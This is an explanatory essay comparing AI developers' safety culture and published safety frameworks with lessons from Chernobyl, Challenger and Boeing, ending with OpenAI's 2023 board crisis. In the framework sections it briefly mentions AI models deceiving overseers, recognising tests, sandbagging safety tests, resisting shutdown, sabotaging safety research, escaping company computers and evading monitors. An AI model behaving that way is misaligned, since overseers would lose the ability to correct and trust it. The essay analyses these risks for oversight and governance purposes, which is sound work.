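# Safety culture at large AI developers: how management weighs catastrophic risk when deciding what to build

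## What is safety culture, and how would it show in an AI company?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed or money. Nuclear experts coined the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and aircraft makers, hospitals and oil companies have since adopted it. It now matters for artificial intelligence because companies that build the most capable AI systems say the technology could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI. This danger is usually called catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm.

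### The companies and their decisions

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest examples. Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, compete with them, but their models trail by varying amounts.

Work on a new model starts with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model until it predicts its training data well. A large run can last for months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company commits the money without knowing exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse harmful requests. Staff then test the model, including for dangerous abilities. Many frontier developers have published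 a safety framework, a set of rules for this testing and for what the company must do when it finds such abilities. The framework usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards or a halt.

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it to the public, if they release it at all. During this internal deployment, the model may already be writing the company's code and helping to build its successor, even though the step can look minor because no customers use the model. A company that later offers the model over the internet can still restrict or withdraw it, but this isn't possible once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone may keep a copy.

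Management has three main chances to change its plans based on its judgement of catastrophic risk: before the training run, before internal deployment and before release. Stopping gets harder each time, because the company has spent more money and the expectations of customers and investors have grown.

### From Chernobyl to Boeing

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran a test on reactor 4 while shutting it down for maintenance. They wanted to see whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. The reactor exploded. Electrical specialists had drawn up the procedure, and the presumption that the test was purely electrical seems to have kept attention off the reactor. The station's safety group never formally approved the procedure. These details come from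 the *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote within weeks of hearing the Soviet account. The report's conclusions included a call for a "nuclear safety culture".

The advisers left the phrase undefined for several years. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The advisers expected everyone in the industry to reply that they did this already. They reasoned that attitudes can't be seen but have visible effects, so they added a long list of questions about things a visitor could check. The questions include whether the board discusses safety, whether managers can name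 changes that came out of safety reviews, and whether managers use a safety problem that delays a plant's restart as an occasion to show that safety comes first.

A year later the same group revised its view of the accident. In 1986 it had relied on a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the operators. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) moved much of that blame to the reactor's design and the institutions around it. Some of the operators' supposed violations had broken no rule, though the advisers still thought several of their actions were badly judged. The control rods could briefly increase the reaction as they dropped from their highest position, so an emergency shutdown could make the situation worse. Engineers had discovered this flaw at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.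 The advisers concluded that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as much as among operators. An inquiry into an AI company's culture would likewise have to start with the people who design and approve its systems.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, adopted in 2011, describes a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals", and names production, schedule and cost as examples. Putting safety ahead of these goals is the demanding part of safety culture, since almost any organisation behaves well when safety requires no sacrifice.

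A company's statements about safety can differ widely from its practice, as they did at Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. In the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* of 2024, it found that Boeing's safety procedures reflected international standards. But senior management and the rest of the organisation were at odds over safety culture, and employees doubted that they could report problems without reprisal. Boeing had been calling safety its highest priority, but the panel, in a passage quoted by The Air Current, saw no objective evidence of a commitment that matched this description. An AI company's safety framework is similarly evidence of what management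 has promised, but only weak evidence that management will do it.

### Two accounts of disaster

Sociologists disagree about whether good habits can prevent catastrophe. Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out surprises, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can foresee most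 of what might go wrong. When a system has both properties, people can neither foresee its failures nor recover from them in time. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds more connections. Perrow therefore proposed a political remedy, that society give up technologies whose worst accidents it cannot bear, including nuclear power.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations because they ran hazardous, complex operations almost without error. Roberts proposed a rough test, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have suffered a catastrophe tens of thousands of times and did not. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld (1999) attributed such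 records to habits of attention. Members of these organisations treat small anomalies as symptoms of a larger problem, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely and prepare to recover from errors. In a crisis, they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

Perrow's theory predicts that a frontier developer will have accidents that no management can rule out. Nobody can fully trace how a large model's billions of numbers produce its behaviour, and companies connect models to other software and to one another, so these systems are almost certainly complex in Perrow's sense. How tightly coupled they are depends on the stage. A training run is loosely coupled because engineers can stop it, save a copy of the half-trained model and resume weeks later. There is much less room for correction once thousands of copies are acting at machine speed in customers' systems,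 and almost none once the weights are published. If Perrow is right, the most important decisions come early, while mistakes can still be corrected, and management should ask whether the world could live with the worst accident before asking how to make an accident less likely.

High-reliability research is more hopeful. It predicts that habits will distinguish one AI company from another, and that a company with the right ones could handle a dangerous technology for a long time. But the organisations it describes had advantages that AI developers mostly lack. Air traffic controllers repeat similar operations all day and learn within moments whether a decision was sound. They also do not learn about disasters by experiment, since a single failure would do too much harm. Frontier developers replace their product every few months, and many favour learning by experiment through iterative deployment,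 which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. This works for ordinary failures, and would work for dangerous ones if smaller versions of them came first. No AI company could pass Roberts's test today either. The absence of a catastrophe may reflect good habits, or it may only mean that earlier models were too weak to cause one.

AI companies have one advantage over the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to keep up with a physical process in the reactor. Before a training run or a release, an AI company's deadlines come from competitors, customers and investors, not from a physical process. If it says it had no time to examine a danger, it has therefore usually chosen not to take the time.

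### How warning signs become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the name "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad has happened so far. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Neither NASA, the US space agency, nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten into one of the rings. The Presidential Commission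 on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, and that management never called for a redesign or grounded the fleet. NASA and Thiokol took each safe flight with a damaged ring as evidence that such damage was safe, and then used the same reasoning to accept slightly worse damage.

By July 1985 the damage to the booster's O-rings was bad enough that NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. On the eve of the Challenger launch, with a forecast of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C), Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees (12 °C) because cold might stop the rings from sealing. Thiokol's managers first backed them, then changed their position. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space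 Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably have postponed the launch if they had. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also described "unrelenting pressure" for more flights while safety programmes were being cut.

NASA still had the habit in 2003, when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. The investigation board (CAIB) found a "pattern of acceptance" at the agency, this time of foam that broke off the fuel tank in flight. An AI company can fall into the same pattern. If a model behaves badly in a test, the company finds an explanation and releases the model, and nothing terrible happens, that release becomes a precedent for accepting the next bad result.

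Thiokol's engineers spoke up, but often a warning never surfaces because the person who noticed the problem also caused it. Just culture, an idea with deep roots in aviation, addresses this by letting staff report errors, including their own, without blame, while still punishing recklessness. The psychologist James Reason counted it among the five components of a safety culture, alongside a willingness to report, learn, adapt and stay informed. The IAEA described the same balance in 1991, saying that managers should discipline gross negligence and repeated failings, but never in a way that teaches people to hide mistakes. Ordinary arrangements can upset that balance. At Boeing, some employees do certification work on the regulator's behalf, and the FAA panel found that the company could still retaliate against them through salaries and furlough rankings. In an AI company, the error might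 be a badly configured test environment or a skipped check, and the engineer responsible may be the only person who knows about it.

### Five signs of seriousness

If attitudes leave traces, these histories suggest where to look for them in a frontier developer.

A formal risk analysis should come before the decision. It is a written assessment of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. A competent analysis at Chernobyl would have had to treat the turbine test as a test of the reactor too. At AI companies, the date of a risk report deserves as much attention as its content, because a report that staff finish after the training run, or on the morning of the release, may describe the decision accurately but cannot have shaped it.

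Safety culture also requires that someone be able to stop a project. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had asked his colleagues to make the launch temperature an engineering decision and to keep programme management out of it. The engineers were able to object, but they could not stop the launch. In an AI company, one would look for a named person or body with the authority to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release, and whose pay and prospects do not depend on whether it goes ahead. If nobody has ever used that authority, it is hard to tell whether no danger arose or people were afraid to use it.

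Delaying a model for safety reasons is probably the most telling sign of safety culture, because it costs money. A company that does this while a rival is selling a model is giving up revenue to act on its stated priorities. But companies also delay models because of bugs, a shortage of chips or a crowded news week, and safety is the most flattering explanation. A company's claim that it delayed for safety therefore needs some evidence beyond its own announcement.

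Safety culture also shows in whether a company keeps its promises. A company binds itself in advance because it expects to be tempted later. NASA's launch constraint was a rule of this kind, but six waivers made it ineffective. Frontier developers make similar promises in their safety frameworks. Some revisions are sensible, since a rule written two years ago may rest on a mistaken view of the danger. But when a company loosens a rule shortly before it would have stopped something, there is more reason to suspect that the company gave in to temptation.

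The last sign is whether the organisation acts on warnings. Soviet engineers had known about the problem with the control rods for three years before the Chernobyl accident, and NASA had had reports of damaged O-rings for more than four years before it lost Challenger. Both organisations carried on anyway. The IAEA advisers' question about which changes came out of safety reviews applies equally to an AI company. If a manager cannot name any, that suggests the company does not act on warnings.

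A company can fake any one of these signs, but faking all five over several years is much harder. Delays and promises kept under pressure should count for more than the documents because they require sacrifice. A developer with excellent risk reports but no record of giving anything up for safety would resemble Boeing as the panel described it.

### Where the comparison weakens

Even a management that showed all five signs might misjudge the danger, because AI developers understand how their systems fail far less well than nuclear and aviation engineers understand how theirs do. Before Chernobyl, reactors had suffered at least three accidents with runaway power, and researchers had deliberately caused such surges to study them. The IAEA advisers could therefore recognise within months how the fuel had burst. Thiokol's engineers could name a temperature below which they opposed launching.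 A developer who worries that a model may deceive its overseers has no comparable figure, and no accepted theory that links a bad test result to the likelihood of a disaster. AI models, unlike rubber seals, also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

Risk analysis in an AI company therefore relies more on judgement, and a precise probability of catastrophe deserves some suspicion. This weakens the engineering half of the comparison more than the organisational half, because at Chernobyl and in the Challenger disaster people failed to use knowledge they already had. An AI company can fail in the same way, even if its science is young.

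There is more disagreement about what a company should do when it can't measure its margin of safety. A cautious manager would say it should leave a wide one. Many AI developers conclude nearly the opposite, that nobody will discover how these systems fail without building and releasing them. Their view depends on the first serious failure being small enough to learn from.

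## Do AI companies analyse catastrophic risk formally before they build?

The leading AI companies do part of this analysis. They test their models for dangerous abilities, describe how those abilities could lead to disaster, and write down which protections they will add. But most of this work concerns models that already exist or are well into training, and the companies rarely state how much risk they will accept.

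### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose current version dates from 15 April 2025, is a useful example because OpenAI has already had to apply its strictest tier. In August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to extend the framework to more of the training process. Two weeks later, it was still using the framework's Critical threshold when it classified its Astra model in *Path to Astra*. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers OpenAI's legal duties in California and the European Union. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

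The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI closely tracks a capability if it meets five conditions: the capability could plausibly lead to harm, OpenAI can measure it, and the harm would be severe, new (nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability currently qualify, each with two thresholds.

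| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a human |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
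| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | The model does research at a superhuman level, or yields a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI applies its firmest rules only to dangers it can measure, which may not be the worst ones. Several of the abilities that matter most for loss of human control are hard to measure, such as a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, sabotaging safeguards, or underperforming on purpose in safety tests. OpenAI lists these separately as research categories. It promises to study them further but sets no High or Critical level for them. It does still require a report on protections against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, for any model that reaches High in a tracked category.

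Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with preset warning levels. If the results leave doubt, they can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with its strongest settings and the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Staff send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which considers the scores but is not bound by them when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

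If the model has crossed the High threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, the part of the framework that most resembles a formal risk analysis. They list the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, describe the protections against each, give evidence of how well these work, and assess the remaining risk. For a malicious user, they might argue that the model refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access. For a misaligned model, they might argue that it can't act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that overseers would stop it. The advisory group can then recommend release, request more evidence or call for stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

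The group must judge whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that this standard is nearly empty, since any dangerous ability requires sufficient protection by definition. Two honest panels could reach opposite conclusions from the same Safeguards Report and both comply with the standard.

### What applies during development, and what only at release

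At the High threshold, most requirements apply at release. OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before it gives outsiders access to the model, but during development it needs only security controls. The rules for cybersecurity are stricter. OpenAI requires protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can break into computers might also get around the company's own restrictions. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines at High list only security controls, although a model at that level is already speeding up work on its successor.

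At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires protections during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. It also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not yet written that standard, but expected to before any model came close to the threshold. Taken literally, the promise would allow development to resume once OpenAI has written the standard, although a separate rule still requires it to put adequate protections in place.

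None of these steps has to happen before an ordinary training run begins. The framework applies to new or updated deployments, including important internal ones. OpenAI will test a partly trained model if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, and it promises extra protections for models it expects to reach Critical. These provisions are sensible, but they depend on a forecast. Management can still start a large run without first approving a written account of what might go wrong.

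### How the other frameworks differ

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of them have capability thresholds, and nine have conditions for halting a release. Eight have conditions for halting development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI.

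Google DeepMind starts with the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. It has thresholds for misalignment as well as for misuse and automated research, whereas OpenAI places much of misalignment in its research categories. According to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), when a model reaches one of Google's alert levels, staff prepare a response plan for its governance bodies.

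Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and judges whether its model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one. It promises to stop development if the model would do so and Meta cannot reduce the risk. A model that makes an already available danger somewhat easier to exploit may not meet the "uniquely" condition.

xAI is more numerical than most. It sets quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control, though it describes these as measures it "may utilize". The numbers are mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's answers or behaviour. A score can show how often a model gives a forbidden answer in a test, but it does not give the probability that somebody builds a weapon.

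Anthropic's policy has changed since METR's comparison. Version 2.2 paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. Anthropic replaced it in 2026 with version 3.0, which relies less on fixed commitments and more on argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The most substantial new element in version 3.0 is a risk report every three to six months.

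### What a published risk report contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm might happen, which models are relevant, what they can do, what protections exist and how large it judges the risk to be. Mowshowitz reviewed the 186-page document claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He welcomed its candour but found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the core threats.

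The chapter on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic names eight pathways to catastrophe, among them sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code, escape from the company's computers and interference in the decisions of major governments. It then defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm that one should expect after protections have done their work, a definition that the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* examines in detail. Anthropic considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each it breaks the risk into three factors:

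risk = (probability that the misalignment exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that protections fail to prevent)

The total is the sum over the three kinds. This is the standard form of a quantitative risk assessment, but Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers. For example, it judges unknown, broad misalignment "very unlikely" and considers it "somewhat likely" that protections would prevent the resulting harm. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of prevention. The chance that misalignment exists and protections fail is then 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. Another reader could just as correctly take them to mean 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about six times as much.

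Mowshowitz also disputed the reasoning, arguing that if broad misalignment had escaped every test, it would be strange to count on the same company's protections to contain it. He did not accept that dealing with eight chosen pathways shows that a ninth would be harmless. Anthropic concedes some of this in its list of limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The company concluded that its argument supported a rating of "very low", but settled on "low" because of the uncertainty.

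The report also contains facts that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to publish. A technical setting had disabled the filters against biological weapons on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted eleven months, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly worrying misuse, but concluded that other such failures had become more likely. It raised its rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, which shows that its risk reporting has some substance.

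A candid risk report can still be poorly argued. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR examined that section of Anthropic's report with access to some confidential material and judged, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the report did not adequately support the conclusion.

The August report covers events up to 15 July and deals with models that Anthropic had already trained, including one it kept for internal use. Its misalignment chapter assesses the risk from current models, not the ones Anthropic intends to build next. The report is therefore a periodic audit, which can influence the next decision but isn't a written case for starting the next training run.

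### What engineers elsewhere would add

A nuclear or aviation engineer lists the hazards and estimates how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The engineer then compares these estimates with the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk above which it will not proceed. The engineer may also have to prepare a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

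AI companies have versions of most of these steps. They define severity and list hazards, though usually from fixed categories. The largest gap is the risk tolerance, which limits how likely a harm may be, for example by requiring that the chance of the model contributing to an attack with a known biological weapon stay below one in 100,000 a year. It is easy to confuse with a capability threshold, which describes something the model can do, such as help a novice make that weapon. A company can respect every capability threshold in its framework and still run almost any level of risk, because the thresholds trigger safeguards without determining how good they must be.

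OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nearly closes this gap. It defines a severe harm as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But the section on accepting risk gives no figure for those levels, so outsiders cannot tell what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept.

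### A nuclear target applied to an AI project

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a guideline that reactor accidents should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of reactor operation. If the builders of an AI system privately put the chance that their project causes a catastrophe within a year at 1%, their estimate would be 10,000 times the Commission's guideline (0.01 ÷ 0.000001). An estimate of 10% would be 100,000 times the guideline.

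Even spread over ten years, the danger is far above the limit. A 1% chance over a decade is about 0.1% a year, or 1,000 times the limit. A 10% chance over a decade is a little over 1% a year, more than 10,000 times the limit. The roughly 95 reactors in the United States, each running exactly at the limit, would together take more than a century to accumulate a 1% chance of a large release.

Engineers reach such small numbers by using several protections against an accident. If the AI project's 1% referred to the danger before any protections, two independent safeguards that each failed once in 100 times would reduce it to one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). This calculation is wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. For example, a model that can tell when it is being observed might pass an alignment test and evade a monitor for the same reason. If a tenth of the first safeguard's failures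 also disabled the second, both would fail together about once in 1,000 times, and the project's risk would be about ten times the limit. If the builders' 1% estimate already includes all planned protections, they would need additional ones to reduce the risk further.

The comparison is rough, since the AI builders' 1% would be a judgement based on little data. They may also believe that a rival would create much of the same danger if they stopped. But a large radioactive release would kill far fewer people than the worst outcomes AI companies discuss, so a limit set in proportion to the harm would be even stricter for AI. Even if the builders had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the risk from a project they rated at 1% would still be 100 times the nuclear limit in the one-year case.

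### The case against numbers, and the reply

Companies have defensible reasons to avoid putting precise probabilities on catastrophic risk. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration. It expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. A precise probability could also make a guess look like a measurement, and managers under pressure could adjust it until the project passed.

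Nuclear power shows that a formal risk analysis can identify real dangers even when its overall estimate deserves little trust. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers later found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of danger, and both contributed to that accident.

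*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally for explicit tolerances. A company that declines to state how much risk it accepts still sets a tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders then have no stated limit to dispute, and it is hard for anyone to notice if the company relaxes its standard. This seems right, and a company could avoid false precision by giving a range, explaining how it arrived at it and naming the evidence that would change its mind. If its experts cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in 10,000, management ought to know that before it approves the project.

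### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI also measured how far the twelve published frameworks fall short of practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four areas. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%.

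| Area | Median score | Score with best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The four figures in the last column average almost exactly 54%, which suggests that the areas count equally towards the total. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, so a company would find few good examples to copy from its competitors. Governance has the highest, probably because AI companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from banks without any new science, but most haven't done so. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

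Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, a serious omission because the technology's abilities often surprise its makers. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of protections they would apply. The researchers also found many qualifiers such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important actions, including pausing development.

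These scores measure what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. They also acknowledge that they record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. This weakness is clearest in the item on risk culture, where a company can earn credit by saying it intends to have a good one. Boeing's manuals would have scored well on such a test. A company with careful habits and a thin document would score badly, while one that hired a skilled policy writer could improve its score without changing any of its decisions. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy that ranked first. The study is therefore more useful for identifying commitments that no company has made than for ranking companies.

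### Which safeguards, or whether to build?

OpenAI's framework takes for granted that the model will exist. The advisory group's possible recommendations all concern the terms on which a model goes ahead. The group is supposed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. The company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

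Companies arguably decide implicitly whether to build a model. If no safeguards are good enough, the company can't release the model, and at the highest thresholds it must stop developing it. The eight companies with conditions for halting development have accepted that some models should not go forward. But these conditions apply only if the company finds, or at least forecasts, a danger. A company that can't detect the danger won't be made to stop, and one that detects it only after training will find it harder to stop. A risk analysis before training would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

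OpenAI moved in this direction during 2026. In August it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The analysis would then come early enough that it could still prevent harm. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for deployment too, such as alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

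OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, most directly addresses whether to build at all. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI should surpass people, and wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. It prefers to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is again a measure of capability, and the proposal sets no maximum acceptable probability of losing control.

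Anthropic's August report has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company, which a decision to build must weigh against the risks. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in late November for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing. If such a law made the assessment due at release, companies could largely comply with documents they already write, but if it were due before the training run, they would have to explain why they should build the model.

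## Who decides, and can anyone inside say no?

At the large AI developers, the chief executive or a small group of senior managers decides whether to release a model. Safety staff advise them, and in some companies a board committee can overrule them. The table lists the main bodies at the three leading companies. There is no public example of one of these bodies stopping a release that the chief executive wanted.

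| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over a release | Power over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends | Recommends, mainly near the Critical threshold |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Can halt it | Can review management's decisions |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Approves jointly with the chief executive (2025 policy) | Approves some decisions (2025 policy) |
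| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | None directly, but elects most directors | None directly |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google | Approve a response plan at an alert level | No published power to approve a run in advance |

### How a recommendation travels at OpenAI

If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concludes that the protections on a new model are too weak, its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

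Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the final say on its decisions. A member who often objected might therefore worry about not being reappointed. The framework also has no rule against members holding equity in the company.

The group makes a few decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, which matters because a model outside the framework never gets a formal review. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. This makes it harder for leadership to overrule the group quietly.

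The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In 2023, the board used its strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, which showed how limited such powers can be in practice.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits for investors. On 17 November, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors could not vote to stop them.

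Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists, and staff who held valuable equity. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was credible. The directors could have held out, but might have ended up controlling a company with almost no staff. Most of those who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

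This may not have been a dispute about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. But some of the statements that damaged trust were about safety approvals. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that he told the board that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

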